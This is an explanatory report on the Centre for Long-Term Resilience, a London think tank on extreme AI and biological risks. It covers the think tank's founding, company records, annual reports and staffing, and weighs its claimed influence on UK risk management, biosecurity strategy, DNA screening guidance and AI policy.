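# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: its founding, annual reports and influence on UK policy

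## What is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and what do its annual reports say?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent, non-profit think tank in Westminster, London. It advises the UK government on extreme risks from artificial intelligence and biology, and on how government manages its most serious risks in general. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former civil servants, founded it. Its staff brief officials and ministers, comment on draft policy, give evidence to Parliament and publish reports. CLTR cannot change policy itself, so its record consists largely of decisions other people took. It has published four annual reports so far, covering 2021 to 2024, which set out its claims to have influenced those decisions.

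### Extreme risk and why government neglects it

CLTR's *About* defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples are pandemics, whether natural or engineered with the help of AI; a growing handover of important decisions to AI systems; AI-driven threats to democracies; and major accidents from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. CLTR also counts nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts as extreme risks, but does not currently work on either.

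The definition sets no threshold for deaths, probability or economic loss. This probably makes it easier to use with ministers, who seldom need a cut-off, but it also makes the definition a poor basis for measurement, since it can cover both a damaged election and a pandemic that kills millions.

CLTR argues for working on such risks by pointing to Covid-19, which it says showed what an extreme event can do but was not the worst one to expect. It thinks misuse of biotechnology or of powerful AI would probably be more destructive, and that governments are less prepared for it. CLTR also argues that immediate political issues constantly pull policymakers away from long-term problems, and it calls this preference for the urgent over the important "a permanent feature of modern government". This suggests that policymakers lack attention more than knowledge, so CLTR offers to act as "extra hands",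 people outside government with the time to turn research into proposals that an official can use.

CLTR adds that relatively small and inexpensive changes would achieve much of what is needed, and compares resilience to an insurance policy. The comparison is reasonable, but only for proposals that can each be shown to cost little and to help when disaster comes. The diagnosis also poses a problem for CLTR, because if distraction is permanent, a minister it persuades this year may well be attending to something else the next. This would explain why CLTR has spent so much effort on who in government is responsible for a risk and who checks that they are managing it, alongside its work on particular threats.

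The founders and nine co-authors first made the case at length in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which begins with the aftermath of the Second World War, when Britain rebuilt its economy, founded the National Health Service and helped to establish international institutions. Toby Ord, the lead author, is an Oxford philosopher who had already written *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival. The other authors included staff and affiliates of two university centres in the same field, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. CLTR says it was also influenced by private-sector risk management and "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where time and money do the most good.

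CLTR's focus areas have changed over time. In 2021, according to its edit history, the user-maintained entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, listed climate change as a third focus alongside AI and biosecurity. In a job advertisement later that year, CLTR gave the third as how governments manage extreme risks, and it kept that focus for years. CLTR's *Strategic Communications Lead*, a vacancy from spring 2026, still listed all three areas. By June, CLTR's *Operations Manager* described the mission as resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks". That may just be a shorter slogan, although a call for contractors the following month also mentioned only the AI and biosecurity units.

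### The founders

Mercer trained as a lawyer. According to CSER's *Angus Mercer*, he was on the senior management team of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He then joined the Department for International Development, the ministry that ran British overseas aid until 2020. He became Head of External Affairs there and also worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office. CLTR's *Angus Mercer* also lists a master's degree in global governance and diplomacy from Oxford.

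Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments. CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther* lists her last posts as strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, and policy and partnerships officer at the Department for International Development. While in government, she co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that helps civil servants choose careers where they can do more good. At CLTR, she led the work with academics.

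The two founders knew how government departments make decisions, but neither came from a laboratory or an AI company. They got technical expertise from the universities, at first through co-authors and board members and later by hiring.

Dannreuther resigned as a director of CLTR on 31 December 2024, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the company register, so the several web pages that still describe her as a director are out of date. On the same day she ceased to be a "person with significant control", the legal term for someone who can direct a company. CLTR's *Our Team* had listed her as "Founder, Director & Head of External Affairs" in May 2024. Gabriella Överödder, previously chief of staff, joined the board in November 2024, along with Piers Millett, who co-wrote *Future Proof*. A job advertisement of July 2025 names Överödder as Director of CLTR.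 Leaving the board does not prove that Dannreuther left the staff, but with a new director in place, she very likely no longer works there. Mercer's name does not appear among the resignations filed up to August 2025.

### When CLTR began

Sources give 2019, 2020 and 2021 as the founding year, and each has some basis. The legal entity, Alpenglow Group Limited (company number 12308171), was incorporated on 11 November 2019. It is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, so it has no shareholders, only members who promise a small sum if it fails. Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited* records that Mercer became a director on the day of incorporation. Dannreuther joined the board on 18 December 2020.

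The matching boards show that this company is CLTR. In May 2024 CLTR named four board members: Mercer, Dannreuther, Anna-Joy Rickard and Richard Parr. The same four people were the active directors of Alpenglow Group Limited at that time. The EA Forum also lists Alpenglow as CLTR's previous name, a detail an editor added in June 2021, within days of the launch of *Future Proof*. The company itself was still called Alpenglow Group Limited in September 2025.

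CLTR began in November 2019 and became publicly known under its present name around the middle of 2021. The phrase "our first two years" in its 2021 job advertisement also points to a 2019 start. Some of the confusion about the founding date may come from CLTR's undated description of itself as "set up five years ago", which a reader in 2025 would take to mean 2020 and a reader in 2026 would take to mean 2021.

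Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist, joined CLTR's board in February 2020, and the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson joined in March. Leung and Nelson later co-wrote *Future Proof*. Nelson left the board in May 2023 and by spring 2024 headed CLTR's biosecurity policy. CLTR has overlapped from the start with the academic network whose ideas it brings to Whitehall, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two.

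### Size

CLTR had only two people for its first two years. In December 2021 it announced its first hires, Jess Whittlestone to head AI policy and Överödder to run operations, and a plan to reach six people by the summer of 2022, according to the notice preserved in Longterm Wiki's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. The company's accounts list eight employees for the year to November 2023 and 15 for the year to November 2024, according to Endole.

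CLTR's team page in May 2024 listed only 11 people, including the founders. Company accounts normally give the average headcount for the year, so either CLTR recruited quickly in the second half of 2024 or its accounts include people who weren't listed on the page. The accounts for the year to November 2025, due by 31 August 2026, should give the next firm figure.

CLTR has almost certainly grown since then. Between November 2025 and early October 2026 it advertised ten staff posts, by a count of the vacancies in CLTR's *News*, and made several calls for contractors. Some of the posts may not have been filled, and some may replace people who left. CLTR was once two people with a list of academic contacts, but it now recruits specialists to run the organisation. Seven of the ten posts were in operations, personnel, communications and fundraising, two were for biosecurity policy staff, and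 one was for the manager of a biosecurity fellowship.

### How CLTR works

The fullest account of CLTR's routine work is an update in its *Our Work* covering March to May 2024. CLTR wrote that much of its work at the time consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government.

CLTR did some of this work out of public view. It sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, which are long-running problems that wear down a society or economy. It advised teams across the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, and completed a brief for the department on how AI developers should govern risk. It also met representatives of the Labour Party, then in opposition, to recommend a structure for managing risk in government based on the "three lines" model. In companies that use this model, one group runs an activity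 and owns its risks, a second sets the rules and monitors the first, and a third audits both independently.

In the same three months, CLTR also did work that is on the public record. It submitted written evidence on the use of AI in government to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee and gave oral evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into engineering biology. It published policy papers on disinformation and on AI tools for biology, an article in the *New Statesman* and a letter in the *Financial Times*.

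The EA Forum also lists red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a plan to find its weak points before events expose them, and helping to place experts inside government. Placements could be the most powerful of all CLTR's methods, because the expert drafts the document instead of commenting on it. Their results are also the hardest to attribute, since a seconded expert works for the department and not for CLTR.

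CLTR's record is hard to check because it comments on government drafts as well as publishing papers. A comment that changes a paragraph in a Cabinet Office draft may influence policy more than a published paper that nobody reads, but only the paper can be dated and compared with what the government later did.

### The annual reports

Four reports have appeared, at irregular intervals.

| Year covered | Published | Delay after the end of the year |
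|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 August 2022 | over seven months |
| 2022 | 22 February 2023 | under two months |
| 2023 | November 2024 | over ten months |
| 2024 | 5 September 2025 | eight months |

As of 24 October 2026, CLTR's news page had neither an annual report for 2025 nor a separate impact report. The delay is not yet unusual, since the 2023 report took even longer. But such delays make the reports less useful to funders. The 2023 report came out after the general election of July 2024, when the ministers whose decisions it covered had already left office. Funders could learn from it what CLTR believed it had achieved under the previous government, but little about its standing with the new one.

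CLTR publishes its reports as PDF files and puts very little of their content on the accompanying web pages. The page for CLTR's *Annual Report 2021* has a file to download and two sentences on what CLTR is, which the page for its *Annual Report 2022* repeats word for word. Neither page includes claims of influence, figures, plans for the following year or admissions of failure. Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* summarises the third report as an outline of the year's activities, advocacy and policy impact. CLTR introduced the fourth in one sentence that described it as an account of its "achievements and high-impact activity" and thanked its funders, staff and collaborators.

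The few widely circulated figures are income figures from the 2022 report. The Centre received over £1 million from a private foundation, which is described but not named on the EA Forum, and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation.

CLTR's dated publications and notices are a better guide to what it was doing in each of the years covered. In 2021 it was making itself known. *Future Proof* came out in June and was covered by *The Times*, *The Telegraph* and *Wired*, among others, and CLTR's stated plan for the year was to triple its team. In 2022 it moved from making a general case to making specific requests, and on 22 September it published separate policy proposals for AI, biosecurity and risk management. Its news list also includes a response that month to the government's plans for regulating AI, evidence to a Commons inquiry in November, and a response in December to the Resilience Framework,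 the government's new plan for civil emergencies, within days of its release.

CLTR's work in 2023 was narrower and more technical. It submitted evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic in February, and published a paper in October on AI and the development of biological weapons. Another paper, in November, covered screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers do not unknowingly sell someone the parts of a pathogen. By the spring of 2024 CLTR was writing for named teams in named departments. Over four years, it went from arguing that government should care about extreme risks to supplying text for people who already did. Its later claims of influence are therefore more specific, but in one respect harder to verify, because more of the work went to officials in private.

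The annual reports are CLTR's own account of its success, and fundraising is one of their purposes. In a notice of October 2025, CLTR described a contractor who would write grant proposals and also create "impact reports". This is not improper, and most charities do the same, but it gives the people who write up the achievements a reason to leave out proposals that went nowhere. Readers need those proposals to calculate a success rate, because ten adopted recommendations would be a remarkable record out of twelve but might be luck out of two hundred.

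### Four checks on a claim of influence

A funder or historian would like to know CLTR's counterfactual influence, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four checks are practical with public documents.

1. Did CLTR ask for the change before the government made it?
2. Does the government document actually contain what CLTR asked for?
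3. Who else was asking for the same thing?
4. Does anyone in government credit CLTR?

In its 2021 job advertisement, CLTR wrote that it had helped to bring extreme risks to the attention of senior policymakers. It then mentioned the Integrated Review, the government's survey of foreign and security policy, which had stressed resilience to "catastrophic-impact" events. The order of the sentences suggests that CLTR caused the passage, though the advertisement did not quite say so. The Review came out in March 2021 and *Future Proof* in June, so the published report cannot be the cause. CLTR may have made the same points privately in 2020, when it already had a board of specialists, but showing that this advice came before the Review would require a dated record of it.

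A shared theme is weak evidence of influence, because almost any government paper on security will mention resilience somewhere. A shared mechanism, such as a particular new post or a particular duty on a department, is much stronger evidence, because two groups are less likely to come up with it independently.

CLTR's claims of influence are most open to doubt when an idea could also have reached government from elsewhere. CLTR says it tries to reflect the ideas of everyone working in its field, so its requests will seldom be unique to it. *Future Proof* had eleven authors, several of them at institutions with their own contacts in government. And in 2020 and 2021, every minister could see the case for preparedness from the pandemic itself.

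Credit from people inside government is the most direct evidence of CLTR's influence, and probably the scarcest. Officials rarely name the outsider who supplied a paragraph, and ministers like to present ideas as their own, so a lack of credit is only weak evidence against CLTR's influence. An official's explanation of what would have been different without CLTR's advice is stronger evidence than its name in a long list of people consulted, which only shows access.

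A claim could pass all four checks and still be wrong about cause if the department had already made its decision and cited CLTR's paper for convenience. Confidential advice may also have changed a policy without leaving any evidence that the checks would detect.

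## Did CLTR change how the UK government handles risk and biosecurity?

CLTR's influence is easiest to check in risk management and biosecurity, because *Future Proof* made proposals in both fields in June 2021, before the government published its main plans for either. The report also gave costs for most of its proposals, with £8.3 million a year for its main reform of risk management and £2 million a year plus a one-off prize of £3 million for the biosecurity proposals it costed. Five years later, the government has done much of what the report proposed on biosecurity, often in a weaker form, but has not made its main reform of risk management.

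### Who should own an extreme risk

Ord and colleagues thought Britain was fairly good at identifying risks but much worse at making anyone deal with them. They found that the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified ranking of the most serious risks, tended to leave out future and low-probability risks. They also found that it did not clearly define the "reasonable worst-case scenario" used for planning and lacked a robust assessment of how well existing defences would cope. The National Risk Register, the NSRA's public counterpart, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people.

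Their remedy was a government version of the "three lines" model. In the first line, units of two to six civil servants inside departments would manage extreme risks. A unit in the business department might protect the electricity grid from solar storms and cyberattacks. The second line would be an Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign a risk to a minister, check the department's plan and hold the minister to account. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of government and answerable to Parliament, which would audit the government's work and look for weaknesses in it. They wanted an endowment to pay for the institute so that later spending reviews could not cut its funding.

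The argument for all this is that a department that neglects an unlikely disaster usually faces no consequences until the disaster happens, so somebody else must have the job of asking about it. Ord and colleagues therefore described the problem as one of accountability more than coordination.

In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026, Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for leaving departments in charge. He said they hold the statutory powers and oversee the relevant agencies, so the centre has to work through them unless those powers are transferred wholesale. He also saw a danger in concentrating everything in one place, because different emergencies need responses from different sectors. These objections apply mainly to a Chief Risk Officer who can give ministers orders, since CLTR's first line leaves each risk with a department. An officer who could only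 advise would avoid them, but would lack the authority that CLTR thinks is missing.

### What the government adopted

The government mostly sided with McGuinness. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it kept the "lead government department" model, under which one department owns each risk. It admitted that Covid-19 had exposed the model's limits, because officials had treated pandemic influenza as a health emergency and done little planning outside the health sector. But it promised only to clarify responsibilities, and said this was "not a radical change". It also created a Head of Resilience to guide best practice and test plans, on condition that the new official would not cut across departments' responsibilities, which the kind of Chief Risk Officer CLTR wanted would have had to do.

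| Request in *Future Proof* | What the government did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Units in departments to own extreme risks | Kept lead departments and promised clearer ownership of complex and catastrophic risks | In part |
| Chief Risk Officer with power over departments' plans | Created a Head of Resilience with a guiding role | In part |
| Independent institute reporting to Parliament | Did not create one | No |
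| Vulnerability assessment in the NSRA | Promised to take more account of vulnerabilities | In part |
| Better coverage of future risks | Lengthened the horizon for some risks and began a separate analysis of chronic risks | Largely |
| Dedicated red team and frequent exercises | Revived the national exercise programme and invited more outside challenge | In part |
| Regular public review of progress on resilience | Introduced an annual statement to Parliament | Largely |

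CLTR's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* welcomed the Head of Resilience, a new resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council and the promise of clear ownership for every risk. It noted that the framework included neither the three lines model nor the Chief Risk Officer. CLTR thought the Head of Resilience might grow into a similar role, but only with real oversight powers and a second reporting line to the chair of an independent institute. It suggested the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that scrutinises the government from outside, as a template. CLTR asked for the three lines model again in March 2023 in its *Response to the ‘Integrated Review Refresh 2023’*.

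The government reported on its progress in December 2023. In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), CLTR welcomed commitments that "largely reflect our recommendations in December", meaning its response of a year earlier. The dates give only weak support for crediting CLTR with these commitments. Of the five initiatives it listed, the government had already promised four, at least in outline, in the Framework itself: restarted exercises, clearer ownership of catastrophic risks, outside experts for the NSRA and a public survey on risk. CLTR's response to the Framework came too late to have prompted those promises. Its earlier advice might have, since it had already argued for a survey and *Future Proof* had recommended frequent exercises. The Framework had also promised the fifth initiative, international work, in general terms. The first item on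 CLTR's list of remaining gaps was still the three lines, with a Chief Risk Officer and a statutory institute.

Others had also asked for these. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the committee itself had called for a chief risk officer, and that a House of Lords committee on risk planning had called for a national resilience institute. Neither had been created. The government's refusal is weak evidence about the quality of CLTR's advocacy if two parliamentary committees could not persuade it either.

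CLTR had briefed Labour on the three lines before the 2024 election. The first objective of the Labour government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 is to continuously assess the country's resilience, and the plan has sections on chronic risks and on sharing risk data. A year later, the UK Government (2026) invited views on a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law behind Britain's emergency planning. The review is an obvious opportunity for CLTR, because giving an institute a statutory footing would require legislation.

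### The five-year horizon and chronic risks

One of the more specific claims made for CLTR, repeated by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, is that it contributed to two changes in risk assessment. The government lengthened the NSRA's horizon from two years to five and started a new exercise on chronic risks. The four checks give a different result for each change.

CLTR raised the subject early. *Future Proof* criticised the NSRA in June 2021 for neglecting future risks, but did not specify a time horizon in years. CLTR published further proposals on risk management in September 2022, three months before the Framework. Ord and colleagues also noted that an external review of the NSRA's methods was already under way, as the Integrated Review had announced in March 2021. CLTR may have influenced the review's conclusions, but its report did not start the review.

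The change to the time horizon for assessing risks only loosely matched CLTR's request. In the Framework, the UK Government undertook to measure "some risks" over five years "where appropriate", whereas CLTR wanted 15 to 25 years for chronic and extreme risks. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) shows that the five-year period then applied only to non-malicious risks, which excludes terrorism and hostile states. CLTR also objected that the register's pandemic scenario still used a 2.5% fatality rate from a 2011 influenza plan, so the assessment now covered a longer period but kept the focus on influenza that *Future Proof* had criticised.

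The match is closer for chronic risks. In December 2022 CLTR suggested that long-term catastrophic risks might need their own register, and in July 2025 the government published something quite similar. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 medium- to long-term risks under seven themes, including biosecurity, and sits alongside the National Risk Register. However, the government had already announced in the Framework that it would treat acute and chronic risks more separately.

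Many others were involved. The UK Government carried out the NSRA review "in conjunction with the Royal Academy of Engineering", which makes the Academy the most likely outside source of the changes. The Lords committee was examining extreme risks in 2021, and its call for an independent institute shows how much its thinking overlapped with CLTR's. The *CSER Submission to CvE on UK National Resilience Strategy* answered the government's consultation and urged more debate on long-term resilience. But CSER is hardly independent of CLTR, since both of CLTR's founders were research affiliates there, as was Sam Hilton, who contributed the risk management chapter of *Future Proof*. The government had also considered a longer horizon before. According to *Fact Sheet 2*, an older UK Government document, the NSRA was originally meant to look 20 years ahead.

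The Framework's account of the review names the Academy but not CLTR. The best evidence for CLTR's influence is its own record of commenting on the Cabinet Office's drafts in spring 2024, more than a year before the analysis appeared. CLTR therefore very probably contributed to the analysis's content. It is much less clear whether CLTR influenced the decision to produce an analysis, and the case for its influence on the five-year horizon is weaker still.

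### The Biological Security Strategy

The second large claim is that the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 relied on CLTR's expertise and network. Two years earlier, *Future Proof* had called for four biosecurity measures: one body responsible for all biological threats, a council to bring government, scientists and business together, a prize for a new method of detecting pathogens, and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

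The council is the most distinctive match. *Future Proof* called it a Biosecurity Leadership Council, and the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) promised a "UK Biosecurity Leadership Council" to work with businesses and other organisations. The name is the same and the job is much the same, so this is probably not a coincidence. However, Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which *Future Proof* had cited as a model, and an official could have borrowed the name from there. The council does not appear in the government's 2026 progress report, which refers instead to a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel chaired by Lord Vallance, the science minister.

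The government made a dedicated minister and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office responsible for biosecurity, instead of creating the national centre that *Future Proof* had preferred. This meets much of the request, but Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, before *Future Proof* did, and by March 2021 the government was already working out where responsibility should sit. The government's 2018 strategy had also covered laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks, so CLTR did not introduce the idea of planning for all three.

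Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen that no doctor thought to test for. *Future Proof* said it could identify new pathogens in "the first few infected patients, rather than months later". Four years later, in his foreword to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* of July 2025, the minister Pat McFadden praised its potential to find "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few patients who become infected", also "rather than months later". The wording is so similar that whoever drafted the foreword almost certainly took it from *Future Proof* or from a later paper that reused it.

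That is good evidence that CLTR's material was circulating inside government, under a different party from the one it was written for. It is weaker evidence that CLTR changed policy, because officials had their own reasons to invest in sequencing. By February 2022 Britain had supplied a quarter of all Covid-19 genomes shared internationally. The government built a service in hospitals instead of relying on a £3 million prize. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report covering the year to July 2026, reports that 18 NHS sites were setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness, and that the average time to diagnosis was seven hours, against two to three days for standard tests.

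The strategy therefore plausibly drew on CLTR's expertise and network, but "relied" is too strong, given how much pressure in the same direction came from the pandemic, Parliament and the government's own scientists.

The public inquiry into Covid-19 also put pressure on the government. Sophie Rose, then CLTR's biosecurity policy manager, wrote CLTR's evidence to the inquiry, *Building the UK's Resilience to Future Pandemic Threats*, which CLTR announced in February 2023. The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness and the use of red teams, both close to what *Future Proof* had proposed. This agreement strengthens the case for CLTR's proposals, but it doesn't prove that CLTR persuaded anyone, because the inquiry heard from a great many witnesses. In its response to the inquiry's second report, the government also promised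 the Cabinet Office a greater role in emergencies that affect the whole system, a small step towards the stronger centre CLTR had argued for.

### How far the government has carried out the strategy

By July 2026, the UK Government had reported progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes and said it was on track to meet its medium-term commitments by 2028. This is its own assessment, but some results are concrete. Fourteen departments and agencies now use the Biothreats Radar, which tracks outbreaks in real time, and officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, took thousands of people through three days of a simulated enterovirus outbreak. The government planned to publish the findings in winter 2026.

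King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued in 2025 that the test of the strategy was whether investment and an operational doctrine would match its ambition. The government has since announced over £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, but some of the work is behind. The hospital testing programme was meant to reach up to 30 NHS trusts and has reached 18 sites, and the new laboratories at Weybridge are still at final designs and interim buildings.

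### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that screen DNA orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Ord and colleagues wanted all DNA synthesis screened, including imported orders, and wanted the government to regulate the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. They would accept self-regulation by companies only if it achieved full coverage.

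In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT on the practical obstacles to screening synthetic nucleic acids. A year later, the government issued its voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025.

A member of the House of Lords asked what ministers thought of that analysis, and Lord Vallance's reply is the clearest official acknowledgement of CLTR's work on biosecurity. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a copy of the exchange, records that DSIT "regularly engages" CLTR, that CLTR sits on the department's advisory panel for engineering biology, and that DSIT invited it to present the study in January 2026. Vallance did not say whether he accepted the findings. He pointed to the voluntary guidance and said DSIT was monitoring how many organisations followed it. His answer shows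 that CLTR has access to the department, but also that the government was still doing less than CLTR had been requesting since 2021.

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the size of the danger. The UK Government wrote in a policy paper that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". If that is right, voluntary guidance is a reasonable response. *Future Proof* held that deliberate biological threats deserve as much concern as natural pandemics, in which case voluntary guidance would be a weak response. Supporters of compulsory screening also argue that it pays for itself. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis, almost certainly CLTR's, that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. That ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

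DSIT has since commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to study how far British suppliers and buyers have taken up screening. In July 2026 the UK Government committed to decide within a year whether to make the guidance statutory. That government left office later in 2026, so the decision may fall to its successor. If ministers make screening compulsory, CLTR will have a stronger claim to influence than it has on the NSRA, because it can point to a dated request, a specific mechanism and a minister's statement that his department listened to it.

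### AI-enabled biological tools

AI-enabled biological tools are models trained on biological data, such as those that predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. They speed up research on vaccines and medicines, but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In March 2024, CLTR published a paper on how the government should deal with misuse of these tools. In a separate statement, it explained why it preferred risk assessments to evaluations for them. An evaluation tests what a model can do, whereas a risk assessment can also consider who might use it and what else they would need. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament, Rose said most of her team's work over the previous year had been on DNA screening or risks at the intersection of AI and the life sciences.

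In its June 2023 strategy, the UK Government warned that the convergence of biology with AI and robotics was creating new security risks, four months before CLTR's first paper on AI and biological weapons. Any influence CLTR had is therefore more likely to be on the choice of remedy. So far there is little to compare with CLTR's proposals, because in July 2026 the government promised only to "scope options to legislate" on several biosecurity matters, including the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology, when parliamentary time allowed. That promise places no duty on the developers of these tools, and it leaves open whether any eventual law would follow CLTR's preference for risk assessments.

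## How did CLTR's AI policy team grow, and what has it influenced?

CLTR began working on AI before it had dedicated AI staff. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof* with Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung. Six months later, CLTR appointed her as its first Head of AI Policy, and she started in March 2022. According to the announcement in Longterm Wiki, she had already advised several government bodies, including the Office for AI.

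By February 2024 Whittlestone was writing with two colleagues, Tommy Shaffer Shane and Ben Robinson. CLTR advertised for an AI policy manager in May 2025, at a salary of £65,388 to £93,723, and for a Director of AI Policy in July, at over £100,000. It hoped to choose the director by mid-September, but announced no appointment on its news page in the following year. At those rates, salaries for a director and three managers would total roughly £300,000 to £380,000 a year. In 2026 CLTR also advertised for a contract infrastructure engineer, at £700 to £800 a day, to work under Shaffer Shane, by then senior policy manager for loss of control.

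That job title reflects a change in the team's subjects. In 2022 it mostly responded to government reviews and parliamentary inquiries, on topics such as Britain's supply of computing power. In 2023 and 2024 it concentrated on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of CLTR's AI page from March 2026, lists four recent reports: two on loss of control, one on security incidents and one on Britain's role in international AI governance. *Future Proof* had given only a few sentences to AI systems with goals of their own, after longer passages on misuse, accidents and damage to society. The team's focus changed as AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which were rare in 2021, became common.

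### The Defence AI Strategy

The team first claimed influence three months after Whittlestone arrived. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), ministers promised to take a broad view of threats from AI, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The phrase appears twice in the document, which is mostly about how to adopt AI quickly. A week later, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, by Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, listed this promise first among the commitments that "reflect our recommendations". They said they had given the ministry feedback on parts of earlier drafts.

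The timing and wording support this claim. "Existential risk" was a term from a small academic field, and people from that field were commenting on the drafts, so they very probably had something to do with its appearance. But five of Whittlestone's six co-authors worked at CSER and the sixth at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another research group, so CLTR deserves only part of the credit. The evidence that the group saw the drafts comes from the group itself.

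The strategy matches *Future Proof* less well on specific measures. *Future Proof* called for Britain to keep AI out of its nuclear command, control and communications altogether, because past near misses suggest that automation makes an accidental launch more likely. The ministry instead promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That would allow AI in an early-warning system, for example, as long as a person took the final decision, but that person could still act on a false alarm. The promise is closer to a recommendation by an American commission, cited in *Future Proof*, that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

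*Future Proof* had also criticised the ministry for calling a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", a standard that no existing weapon met. The strategy has a more practical five-step scale of oversight, from human-operated systems to ones that make independent decisions within goals set by people, but the scale does not define a lethal autonomous weapon. Ord and colleagues had also asked for systems to be tested throughout their lives, at £200,000 a year, and the ministry promised a centre to assess the vulnerabilities of AI systems.

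CLTR and its partners had probably influenced a sentence about extreme risk, but the ministry had not yet made anyone responsible for acting on it. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice, and proposed an advisory panel to help it do so. They also wanted the ministry to recruit AI safety specialists, consider the three lines model, and explain when it would decide that the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits.

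CLTR returned to defence on 8 July 2026, when it responded to the government's Defence Investment Plan, published on 30 June. CLTR discussed AI first and called threats from AI "one of the defining security challenges of our time". Because the plan was already published, the response could influence only how the government carries it out.

### The Bletchley Park summit and the promised AI law

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Before the summit, CLTR had worked with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, on *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers published that August. In a profile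 from before the summit, TIME reported that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising UK officials on the technical side of AI policy. She had also joined unofficial talks with Chinese researchers and worked with leading AI companies on safety policy, although she doubted their claims that large benefits to society were imminent.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the summit in June, so the August guide did not prompt it. Whittlestone's advice may have shaped the agenda, but by then AI companies, academics and other governments were also pressing their views on the same officials. Her work before the summit is good evidence of access to officials but weak evidence of influence on any particular decision. CLTR still had access before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, when it commented on the draft of an international scientific report on AI safety and joined a round table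 with Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT.

In the UK, CLTR mainly asked for regulation. In February 2024, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson wrote for CLTR that Britain was heading in the right direction on AI but "must move faster". That spring, CLTR advised DSIT on how to regulate frontier AI. It hoped its risk governance brief for the department would inform future regulation and improve AI companies' own practices, so the brief's influence did not depend entirely on Parliament passing a law.

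Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim without naming a bill. In September 2025 CLTR still described "the UK AI bill" as forthcoming, and in March 2026 it listed support for frontier AI regulation as current work. The government that made the promise has since left office, so a bill now depends on its successor. Without a statute, there is no law to compare with CLTR's advice, and its work on regulation has had little visible effect so far.

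### Reporting AI incidents

In June 2024 CLTR published a more specific proposal, by Shaffer Shane, for reporting AI incidents. It aimed to close a gap in Britain's approach, which relies mainly on existing regulators, each with its own sector. There is an obvious regulator to tell about a fault in an AI medical device, but there may not be one for a fault in a general-purpose chatbot. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists the kinds of incident that CLTR thought DSIT would miss: failures of AI in public services, bias in large models that other products depend on, deliberate misuse, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

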